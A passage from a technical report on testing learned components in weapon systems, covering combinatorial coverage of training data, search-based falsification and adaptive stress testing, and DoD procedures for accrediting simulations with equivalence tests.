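Small arrays are useful only if failures depend on few factors. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST began to study this in 1999 by working out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each recorded failure. One medical device, for example, failed when its altitude setting was zero and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres per minute, which makes two factors. Bryce and colleagues give the cumulative results for five kinds of software:

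| Factors involved | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect. Kuhn is more cautious in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calling the data "certainly not conclusive".

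*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) suggests that the columns differ because simple faults may disappear first as people use a product, leaving the complex ones. Pairs accounted for 93% of failures in the NASA database, which was still in development and had tens of testers, but only 62% in network software with hundreds of millions of users. If Kuhn is right, a team testing a weapon component that developers have already debugged should test higher-order combinations than a team testing a first version.

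### Gaps in training and test data

Teams can also count combinations in data they already have. Combinatorial coverage is the proportion of possible combinations that appear in a dataset D:

CCₜ(D) = (t-way combinations that appear in D) ÷ (all valid t-way combinations)

If the seeker's training images contain 140 of the 149 pairs, their pairwise coverage is 94%. For learned components, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing one dataset with another. Their measure, set-difference combinatorial coverage, is

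SDCCₜ(A, B) = (t-way combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (t-way combinations in A)

If A is a test set with all 149 pairs and B is the training set, the result is 9 ÷ 149, or 6%. Swapping them gives zero, because the test set contains every pair in the training set.

Lanus and colleagues applied the measure to satellite images with and without aircraft. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* reports that the data comprised 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, each described by 12 features with three levels. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse in the north, while a model trained on the smaller northern set did no worse in the south. Of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern ones. This difference explains why the model trained on more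 images transferred less well, which the sizes of the datasets would not predict, but the evidence comes from one pair of regions and the explanation came after the result.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues ran a larger experiment for the Army Research Laboratory, described in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022). They trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a region on a map that a second network had learned from upright digits. They counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its six pairs of factor values never occurred in the upright images.

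| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Pairs missing from upright images | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered | Accuracy, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 161 | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 375 | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 1,683 | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 2,126 | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 3,152 | 21% | 9% |

At every angle the network did much worse on uncovered images, so the gaps can help a tester find hard cases. But the proportion of missing pairs was a poor warning of the overall decline, staying between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The number of uncovered images was a better indicator, rising from 161 to 3,152. At 90°, the network misclassified 79% of the covered images, so coverage gave little assurance of correct classification.

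Cody and colleagues do report that accuracy correlates with the measure in the opposite direction, which is the proportion of pairs in the upright images that are missing from the rotated ones. That proportion rose from 4% to 28%. They present this correlation as refuting Li and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural images. But Li and colleagues measured coverage of neurons inside the network, so a correlation for image features doesn't show that their result was wrong.

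In initial experiments without the fourth factor, the learned map, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation barely changes the other three factors. They knew that rotation was the problem, so they could add a factor that responded to it, but a weapons team may not know what will change between the training data and the battlefield. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) pursues a related remedy by learning a representation of the data before measuring its coverage.

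Cody and colleagues also compared a network trained on digits rotated by 15° with one trained on digits at 0°, 15° and 30°. On test digits rotated by 30°, 45° and 60°, the broader training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 and raised accuracy on covered images from 75% to 85%. But the broader set also had a third more images and included one of the test angles, 30°, so better coverage may not explain the higher accuracy. Further training on uncovered images alone did not improve average accuracy, while sampling more widely from the regions that contained them helped.

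### Covering an operating envelope

Civil aviation is moving towards requiring this kind of coverage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to show that test data cover the whole operating envelope of a learned component, but does not say how to measure this. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose a method and apply it to VerticalCAS, an experimental neural network that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

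The network has five inputs: the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 levels gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues fixed the intruder's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000.

They then removed combinations that could not lead to a near collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute at most can close a gap of about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds left, and a near collision defined as a separation below 100 feet, the largest height difference that matters is

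h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

At ten seconds this is 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

The existing simulation data contained 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and the result shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its variety. The method lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

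The physical limit on closing speed is a solid reason to exclude a combination. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is less safe, because a faulty network might tell an aircraft to climb when it is descending safely below the intruder. Ignoring the previous advice leaves out one of the network's inputs, and the network could misbehave for only one of that input's nine values. Stefani and colleagues justify leaving it out by saying that it keeps advice consistent over time and does not describe the encounter's geometry.

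Their criterion is also much stricter than pairwise coverage. Before any exclusions, covering every pair of values for the three remaining inputs would take at least 100 × 60 = 6,000 tests, while covering every full combination would take 192,000. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even complete coverage would show only that at least one scenario fell in each combination, not that the network gave good advice there.

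Coverage does not show whether data have the right proportions. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found that their data filled about 90% of the levels for height difference but clustered within 500 feet of zero. Their target distribution, chosen by expert judgement, spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The data clearly failed to match the target on one measure but matched it well on another. A team that wants to estimate performance in use therefore needs to justify its target distribution and its measure, as well as filling gaps in coverage.

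### Open test tools

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has funded open-source Python tools for this work through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) programme. The tools are mainly for computer vision. The MAITE library defines common interfaces so that testers can use the same model and dataset with different tools. DataEval checks datasets for duplicates, outliers, imbalances and gaps. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters images to imitate changes in the sensor or the surroundings, such as blur or haze.

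For the seeker, a team could use NRTK to add haze to clear images of netted launchers and see whether detection falls. This costs far less than waiting for fog, but the team would still need evidence that the artificial haze resembles real haze in infrared. DataEval can look for gaps without a list of factors. It compares images using numbers that a network has computed for each one, and identifies those with few close neighbours. This may reveal a thinly covered condition that nobody had thought to list, but not a condition that is missing entirely, because there is then no image to flag.

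### Unlisted factors, continuous images and learned faults

Kacker and colleagues warn that combinatorial tests may not reveal faults involving factors that the testers left out, and designed experiments have the same limit. If testers drive every vehicle to its position shortly before each trial, all the engines will be hot, and an infrared seeker might learn to rely on that heat. The team could test all 864 combinations many times and never discover that the classifier misses tanks with cold engines.

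Running the trials in random order, where the schedule allows, makes the team less likely to mistake the effect of one condition for that of another. If all the fog trials took place in the morning, for example, the team might mistake an effect of time of day for an effect of fog. Randomising does not help with conditions that never vary during the trials. To find such conditions, the team needs people who know the sensor and the mission, records of conditions that were not part of the plan, and images from other sources.

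Continuous conditions are also difficult to cover because each level contains a range of values. "Fog" might include any visibility from 50 metres to a kilometre, and "front" might include every angle within 45 degrees of the nose. One image in each combination leaves nearly all of these possibilities untested. Software testers also divide continuous inputs into levels, but they can often take the boundaries from a specification, for example at a pressure of 10 if the program treats lower pressures differently. A neural network has no specification listing where its behaviour changes. Finer levels reduce the risk of missing a small region of failures but quickly increase the number of tests. Testers can at least vary the exact distance, angle and visibility each time they repeat a combination.

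It is uncertain whether the interaction rule applies to learned components. The rule makes sense for ordinary code because a fault often sits inside a few nested "if" statements, and the number of factors involved is the number of conditions needed to reach it. A network computes its answer from all the pixels together, and its failures may depend on a texture or an arrangement of shadows that no named factor describes. None of the five kinds of software in NIST's table includes a learned component.

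Kuhn cites accidents to support the extension to autonomous systems. In one, a car's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In another, sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of at least three factors, including the car's angle, the rain and the position of the sun. These cases show that combinations matter, but they can't show that testing combinations of three or four factors is usually enough. Investigators can name only the factors they recognise, and nobody has counted the failures that can't be explained by a few factors.

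A programme could investigate the question for its own component by rendering all 864 combinations in simulation. With perhaps 100 varied images of each, that makes 86,400 images, a modest number for a computer. The team could then count the factors needed to describe each region of poor detection. If two or three are always enough, the team has some reason to use a small array for the expensive trials with real vehicles. If detection varies widely among images of the same combination, the list omits something that affects detection, and a larger array of the same factors won't add it.

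## Searching simulated scenarios for failures

With a covering array, testers choose every test before running any. That suits the seeker's 864 combinations, but a learned flight controller faces sequences of events, which are far too numerous to list. If a gust can take five strengths and changes once a second, a 50-second flight has 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴, possible gust sequences. Testers therefore use a search program, which uses the results of earlier simulated flights to move later ones closer to failure.

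Testers first describe a scenario as a list of numbers and set a range for each. The program then runs a scenario, scores how close it came to breaking a requirement, and uses the scores so far to choose the next. Suppose a flight controller must never descend below 150 metres, and testers vary the speed of a downdraught and the moment it begins. The score is the lowest height minus 150. Four invented runs might go like this:

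| Run | Downdraught | Begins at | Lowest height | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m/s | 10 s | 212 m | +62 |
| 2 | 10 m/s | 10 s | 190 m | +40 |
| 3 | 10 m/s | 25 s | 168 m | +18 |
| 4 | 14 m/s | 25 s | 141 m | −9 |

A stronger downdraught lowered the score, so the program kept that change and tried a later start, which lowered the score again. The fourth run violated the requirement. If each run had returned only "pass" or "fail", the first three would all have returned "pass", and the program would have had no basis for choosing what to change next.

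For the seeker, the score could be how far the network's confidence exceeds the threshold for accepting a target, and the program could vary visibility, distance and viewing angle. Search is less helpful for a factor like camouflage, because values such as "none" and "netting" have no gradual steps between them.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a counterexample to a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding a starting condition and an input signal that make the simulated system violate the formula. The operator G ("globally") means that a condition holds throughout an interval, and F ("eventually") means that it holds at least once. For the flight controller, engineers might write

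φ = G[0,60] (h > 150) and F[0,20] (|h − h_c| < 15)

where h is the height and h_c the commanded height, both in metres. The aircraft must stay above 150 metres for 60 seconds and come within 15 metres of its commanded height in the first 20.

The score, called robustness, follows from the formula:

ρ = min { min over 0–60 s of (h − 150), max over 0–20 s of (15 − |h − h_c|) }

"Globally" takes the worst moment, "eventually" takes the best, and "and" takes the worse of the two results. If the lowest height is 168 metres and the aircraft gets within 11 metres of its commanded height, the two margins are 18 and 4, so ρ = 4. A negative value means the aircraft broke the requirement, and *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (2018) describes the size of that value as the distance from satisfying the requirement. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification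 (Extended Version)* (2015) credits this kind of score with making falsification by optimisation possible, because true-or-false answers don't suit the optimisers.

Engineers have to choose the units carefully. If they add the 7 g limit to the formula, its margin will be a few g, while the height margin may be hundreds of metres. The g margin will then nearly always be the minimum, so height will not affect the search until the aircraft is almost at the height limit. Dividing each margin by a typical value avoids this.

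The minimums and maximums also give the score sharp corners and many separate low points. Falsification tools therefore tend to use optimisers that don't need slopes. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a worse run to escape a low point that isn't the lowest.

### Adaptive stress testing

Almost any aircraft will crash in a bad enough gust, so engineers also want to know which failures could plausibly happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely path to a failure. They treat the disturbances as the moves of an adversary, which reinforcement learning trains to defeat the system under test. At each time step the adversary sees the simulation's state s, chooses a disturbance x and collects a reward:

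- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p is the probability (or probability density) of that disturbance
- R_E at the end, if the run ended in failure
- −d at the end, if it did not, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely sequences have a higher total reward. Three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001 and a total reward of −6.9. One violent gust with a probability of 0.001, between two ordinary ones at 0.5, has a joint probability of 0.00025 and a reward of −8.3. If both sequences cause a crash, the three moderate gusts have the higher reward. R_E must be large enough that an unlikely failure has a higher reward than a likely near miss.

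Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The method treats the system as a black box, so it would work the same way on a neural network, although ACAS X is not one. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the researchers couldn't read. So at every step the adversary chose seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random-number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the encounter exactly.

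To choose seeds, the adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far. At each point in the tree it either adds a new seed or follows the existing one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

Q is the average reward that followed the seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the seed has been tried there, and c is a constant. The second term favours rarely tried seeds. When the search leaves the tree, it finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates Q along the path. It also limits the number of different seeds tried at each point to about 0.5 × N^0.85, or 25 after 100 visits, so that it returns to promising seeds instead of always trying new ones.

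In the main experiment, two aircraft carried ACAS X and started from positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar tracks. Sensors were perfect, and pilots obeyed exactly five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The adversary controlled how they flew the rest of the time. A failure was a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search ran 2,000 simulated encounters from each of 100 starting positions and found near collisions from 18 of them. With three aircraft, it found them from 25 of 100. Ordinary random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time.

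The three-aircraft searches exposed a design fault. ACAS X decides which aircraft climbs and which descends separately for each pair, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system then instructed all three to climb at the same rate, which did not separate them. The ACAS X team already knew about the fault and was working on it, so the search had found a real problem without being directed to it.

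Other failures were less informative. In some, a pilot flew hard in the opposite direction to the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards one passing above or below. Lee and colleagues consider the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. The credibility of the "most likely" failure depends on how realistically testers set the probabilities of the adversary's actions.

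A differential version runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 paths that led to a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, the older system it replaces, and 39 that did the reverse. A weapons programme could run a retrained network against its predecessor in this way to find failures that the retraining introduced.

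### The range adversarial planning tool

A test range may have time for only a couple of dozen live trials, and testers learn little from a trial whose result they can already predict. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), with DoD funding, to help choose which trials to run. RAPT looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. For instance, moving an obstacle slightly might make an underwater vehicle abandon its mission.

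A simulated mission can take hours, so RAPT uses a surrogate model, a cheap prediction of the outcome based on completed runs. The version that Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe fits a Gaussian process, which predicts both the score and its own uncertainty at every untried point. It favours points where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, however. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, replaced the Gaussian process with a simpler rule based on the K nearest completed runs:

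M(X) = σ_K^g × d_K^v

Here σ_K measures how much the outcomes of those runs differ, d_K is their average distance from the candidate scenario X, and g and v are weights. When outcomes are categories such as success and failure, Mullins uses the share of pairs of runs with different outcomes for σ_K.

Take four neighbours, with both weights equal to 1. If two succeeded and two failed, four of the six pairs disagree, and at an average distance of 0.1 the candidate scores 0.067. If three succeeded and one failed, three pairs disagree, but at a distance of 0.2 the candidate scores 0.10 and runs first. The complete procedure is:

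1. Run a random batch of scenarios.
2. Generate many candidates and calculate M for each.
3. Run the candidates with the highest M, add the results, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
4. Group the runs by outcome, pair each with its nearest neighbour from a different group, and keep the closest pairs.

On a mathematical test function with three inputs and known boundaries, Mullins's search needed 12,100 runs to cover 90% of the boundary, compared with 26,200 evenly spread runs. The gain was smaller on a simulated underwater mission with 18 parameters, even after Mullins added a step that gives more weight to influential parameters. With 883,000 valid runs from the search and 850,000 evenly spread ones, the search reduced the average distance to a boundary by only about 10%, but it collected at least 50% more samples on each of the rarer boundaries.

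A candidate scores zero if its neighbours all had the same outcome, however far away they are. The search can therefore miss a small patch of failures in a region where every run so far has succeeded. This is a good reason to spread some of the runs evenly across the scenario space, as Mullins did with 30,000 of the 150,000 scenarios generated for a sea trial.

The trial took place at the US Navy's Keyport range in November 2017 and used a small underwater vehicle and 13 parameters. About 123,000 simulations finished, and Mullins chose five boundary pairs from them for the 24 runs available at sea. Mullins also simulated about 2,000 variations of each chosen scenario to see what else the vehicle might do.

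At sea, the currents barely resembled the simulator's tidal data, and the vehicle's speed was different too. Two scenario pairs went as predicted, though bad weather allowed only one attempt at one of the pairs. In another pair, the vehicle made the expected decision about a waypoint but then took a different route. In the last two, both scenarios fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the scenarios' settings. Mullins counts the trial as a success because every behaviour seen at sea had appeared in simulation. The simulator was better at predicting what the vehicle might do than when it would do it. The vehicle ran hand-written decision software, and a learned controller may have more boundaries in less obvious places.

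Random effects make boundaries harder to find. In *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019) blurred the boundaries of a test function and found that, with enough noise, the search did no better than evenly spaced samples. In their vehicle simulation, increasing navigation drift eventually made the whole test space look like a boundary. Grouping the runs by continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint, gave much more stable results than grouping by success and failure.

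### Learned adversaries and generated scenarios

Recent research on learned adversaries has concentrated on self-driving cars. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system by Zhang and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning agents alter the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The agents' reward includes the time left before a collision, and they produced more unusual failures than random sampling did. Xu and colleagues trained an agent to improve the prompts from which a language model writes scenarios, and rewarded the agent for rare events. According to the survey, AI-assisted methods are hard to interpret and reproduce, and depend heavily on proprietary resources. This could be a serious obstacle for a weapon, because an accrediting official may want to rerun the tests years later. Saving the generated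 scenarios as well as the generator would help.

An adversary that moves has to anticipate what the system under test will do. The evaluation in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) records the tested car's path, generates another vehicle's path to attack it, and then reruns the scenario with both. The tested car may react in the second run and escape. An attack planned against a recording therefore takes little computation to generate, but may be weak against a system that responds well.

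Autonomous racing is somewhat closer to air combat, since the vehicles are fast and compete with one another. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* grows a tree of possible manoeuvres to find crashes during overtaking. It found crashes with every path planner tested, and several times more than a random search.

Selmonaj and Schneider (2025), in *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, trained simulated fighter pilots by reinforcement learning and linked them to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, where people can fly with or against them. Their aims are training, teamwork and new tactics, not searching for failures. A test team could use a similar link to train opponents that make a learned pilot exceed its height or g limits. The team would need to change the reward, because an opponent trained to win may settle on one tactic that works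 and never expose the pilot's other weaknesses.

All these methods assume that testers can describe scenarios within stated limits. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that AI agents weaken this assumption. These agents choose which sources to consult and which tools to use, and those that keep a memory may behave differently when testers repeat a scenario. Searching for failures is much easier with a seeker or flight controller whose parameters are fixed.

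### Failure rates and empty searches

As with tests chosen for unusual internal states, the share of searches that end in failure doesn't estimate the failure rate in use. Lee and colleagues found near collisions from 18% of their two-aircraft starting positions. They also cite a study that estimated the risk for a later ACAS X version by sampling nearly six million encounters at random from a model of the same airspace. It found a near-collision probability of 0.017%, about a thousandth of the share found by searching.

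A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. For the other 82 starting positions, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Testers cannot easily measure how much a search has covered, either. Mullins could report boundary coverage for the mathematical functions, but not for the 18-parameter mission, because nobody knew where its boundaries were.

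If the disturbances come from a finite list with known probabilities, the probability of any failing sequence is a minimum for the overall failure probability. The three moderate gusts above would put it at no less than 0.001 for that starting position. Finding more failing sequences raises the minimum, but no number of searches gives a maximum. For ACAS X even the minimum is unavailable, because the disturbances are continuous and Lee and colleagues report probability densities, which can only rank failures against each other. Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate by weighting each failure to correct for how much the search inflated its frequency.

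Guaranteeing coverage is also possible, but it can take many runs. Monte Carlo tree search approaches the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee a good answer after a fixed number of runs. A guarantee from finitely many runs needs a bound on how fast the score can change. Suppose engineers can prove that the lowest height changes by at most 8 metres for each 1 m/s change in downdraught. If they test every whole number of metres per second, every untested speed in the range is within 0.5 m/s of a tested one, so the lowest heights at those two speeds differ by at most 4 metres. If every run then clears the 150-metre limit by more than 4 metres, the simulated controller meets the limit throughout the range.

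With 20 values for each parameter, the same argument needs 64 million runs for six parameters and about 2.6 × 10²³ for 18. It also depends on the bound, which testers can't establish by watching a neural network behave smoothly in the runs they chose. They would need to prove it from the network's parameters and the equations of flight. Any such guarantee applies only to the simulator, which may be wrong.

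Mutation testing can check the search with fewer resources. A team could make 20 copies of the flight controller, each altered to fail in a small, known set of conditions, and give the search 50,000 runs on each. If the search finds 19 of the 20 faults, then finding none in the real controller is reasonable evidence that it has no similar fault. If the search finds only five, the team needs to improve it before concluding much from a search that finds no faults.

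## Accrediting the simulations used as evidence

Search software can test a learned controller against thousands of simulated gusts overnight, but the results describe only the simulated aircraft. The weapons programme still has to show that the real aircraft would behave in much the same way.

Programmes use simulation because they can't get most of the evidence by other means. Live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, according to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the Pentagon's operational tests. Smith (2018) explains in *Joint Simulation Environment*, a Navy briefing on the simulator for the F-35 fighter, that test ranges cannot host a significant share of that aircraft's operational test points.

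Learned components increase the demand for simulation. The invented seeker has 864 combinations of conditions, and each needs many images. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may crash thousands of times before it flies well, so developers also train it in a simulator. If they then test it in the same simulator, an error in the aerodynamic model can affect both the training and the test without showing up in either.

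### The US procedure

The Department of Defense (DoD) sets out the main procedure in Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual applies when a simulation supplies official results in place of live data that an operational or live-fire test requires. Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), specifies the minimum records required for all simulations.

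The work starts with a statement of intended use. DoD wants the statement to cover the kind of problem, how the team will run the simulation, and the type of output. For the seeker, it might read: "Estimate the detection rate for four vehicle types in clear or foggy daylight, by running rendered images through the missile's own network, to support a fielding decision."

The next step is to set the acceptability criteria. For operational tests, the accreditation authority is the operational test agency, a service's own testing organisation. DoD requires the agency to write an accreditation plan at the beginning, including how much uncertainty it will accept. DoD sets no numerical threshold, so the agency has to choose one, such as a simulated detection rate within ten percentage points of the real one. Choosing early is important because, once the results are in and a production decision is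 pending, it is tempting to pick a margin that the simulation already meets.

The simulation's manager then writes a verification and validation plan. It lists the quantities to compare, the conditions to vary, and any fixed or missing conditions that might matter. It must also justify the number of live trials, for example with a power analysis. DOT&E must receive the plan for any programme on its oversight list at least 30 days before the test, the accreditation or the official runs.

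Manual 5000.102 has much less detail on verification than on validation. One concern is that a simulation built from several models can give wrong results even if each model is acceptable alone. This happens, for example, if one model supplies air temperature at ground level and the next requires it at the missile's height.

Testers validate a simulation by comparing its results with live ones under matching conditions. They must not use data that developers used to "create, fit, or train" the simulation. If the simulated tanks were built from infrared pictures of three particular tanks, agreement with those pictures does not validate the simulation. Simulations of enemy equipment are harder to validate because the test range may not have any of that equipment. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately.

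Testers will have no live data for some of the operating envelope. DoD tells them to keep this part small and, in some cases, lets them extend live results using physical laws. It also lets them validate a simulation piece by piece if they check the connections between the pieces. Both methods work better for the simulated image than for the network's response to it. Physics can predict how much fainter a tank's heat looks at five kilometres than at three, but no comparable law predicts what a neural network will do with the fainter image.

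Finally, the agency decides whether to accredit the simulation. Accreditation must come before the official runs unless DOT&E grants a waiver, and it can cover just part of the envelope. The agency's report must explain what the remaining uncertainty means for the intended use. DOT&E then independently analyses the validation and the results for the programmes it oversees, so accreditation doesn't oblige it to rely on them.

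### Comparing live and simulated results

Suppose the seeker detects 96% of tanks in simulated fog. The team then flies it past real tanks in fog 20 times, and it detects the tank on 18 passes, or 90%. If the real rate were 96%, the seeker would detect 18 or fewer about 19% of the time, so a standard significance test finds no significant difference.

That is weak evidence of agreement. With 18 detections in 20 passes, a 95% confidence interval for the real detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so the simulation could be 26 points too optimistic. A team that flew only five passes would be even less likely to find a difference, so if "no significant difference" were the acceptance rule, a programme could improve its chances of acceptance by collecting less data.

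An equivalence test avoids this by making the team demonstrate agreement. The team calculates an interval for the difference between the simulated and live rates, and accepts the simulation only if the whole interval lies inside the margin chosen in advance. With live rate p_L from n_L trials and simulated rate p_S from n_S trials, an approximate 90% interval is

(p_S − p_L) ± 1.645 × √[p_L(1 − p_L) ÷ n_L + p_S(1 − p_S) ÷ n_S]

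If the true difference is at or beyond the margin, the simulation has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The approximation is poor when samples are very small or rates are near 0 or 100%.

In the following invented case, the margin is ten points. The team flies 100 live passes and renders 5,000 images in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Live | Simulated | Difference (points) | 90% interval (points) | Within margin? |
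|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no netting | 97% | 92% | −5 | −8 to −2 | Yes |
| Clear, netting | 93% | 88% | −5 | −9 to −1 | Yes |
| Fog, no netting | 88% | 86% | −2 | −7 to +3 | Yes |
| Fog, netting | 62% | 74% | +12 | +4 to +20 | No |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 0 | −3 to +3 | Yes |

The simulation looks perfect on average only because its pessimism in clear weather offsets its excessive optimism about netted vehicles in fog. The agency could reasonably accredit it for the first three conditions and exclude the fourth. The clear-weather differences are statistically significant but small enough to accept, so statistical significance alone doesn't disqualify a simulation.

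The team also has to plan for enough live trials. If the simulation is exactly right and the detection rate is about 90%, an 80% chance of showing agreement within ten percentage points takes about 80 live passes per condition, and within five points about 310. Either number is too many to fly in all 864 combinations, so the team needs a designed experiment and a model that pools the results. The team can add a term to the logistic model described earlier for whether a trial was live or simulated, and let that term interact with conditions such as fog and netting. The interactions then estimate where the simulation departs from reality.

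If the passes come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, the intervals are nearly 40% wider. The interval for netted vehicles in clear weather then extends to about −11, and the simulation no longer meets the criterion for that condition.

DoD distinguishes this kind of random uncertainty from systematic error, which more runs cannot reduce. Rendering another 50,000 images would give a very precise simulated rate of 74% for netted vehicles in fog, but that rate would still be about 12 points too high.

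### Agreement on the network's own outputs

Manual 5000.102 has no separate rules for simulations that feed images to a neural network, but such simulations need an extra kind of comparison because the network also uses patterns that a person would ignore. A person checking a rendered tank looks at the shape, the shadows and perhaps the exhaust. The network may also react to rendering flaws, such as edges sharper than any real lens produces, ground textures that repeat, or noise that is too regular.

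Testing in simulation can underestimate or overestimate a network's performance in the field. A network trained on real images may do worse on rendered ones, which leads to an underestimate. Overestimates are more dangerous. Suppose developers have thousands of real pictures of tanks and buses but none of a foreign missile launcher, so they render the launchers. The network may learn to identify launchers by the unnaturally clean edges in the rendered images. It will then detect nearly every launcher in the simulator but may miss them all in the field.

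Visual realism is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulated image is good enough. The network has to react to the image as it would to the real scene, and it may do so with a crude image but not with a realistic one. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted a similar requirement for the F-35 simulator, which had to be "right at the digital level" as well as look right.

Testers can compare a simulation with live trials using pairs of images. They record the vehicle's position, the weather and the viewing angle on each live pass, render the same scene, and run both images through the same version of the network. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the network detects the vehicle in both images of 82 pairs, only the real image of 8, only the rendered image of 8, and neither image of 2. Its detection rate is 90% on both real and rendered images, but the simulation reproduces only two of the ten real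 misses. The simulation might be good enough for estimating the average detection rate, but it would be nearly useless for a scenario search.

The network's confidence gives more information than its yes-or-no answers. If confidence averages 0.95 on real tanks and 0.75 on rendered ones, there is a gap even if the network classifies every image as a tank. Non-targets need their own pairs of real and rendered images, because a simulator may render tanks well and buses badly. To find the cause of a gap, engineers can add lens blur or sensor noise to the rendered images, one effect at a time, and see which brings the network's outputs closer to those for real images. They need fresh live images for the validation, because they used the first set to tune the simulator.

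For a learned flight controller, the simulator must also reproduce motion accurately. Engineers can replay the control movements recorded on a real flight and compare the simulated path with the real one. An error of 0.2 metres per second in the rate of climb adds up to 12 metres in a minute, most of the 15-metre tolerance in the earlier example. Engineers also need to compare complete simulated and real flights with the controller running, because the controller may correct a small error in the simulated motion or make it worse. Aircraft such as the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown under learned control, make this comparison possible. Even with hand-written decision software, simulated and real missions can differ noticeably, as they did in Mullins's sea trial.

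### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

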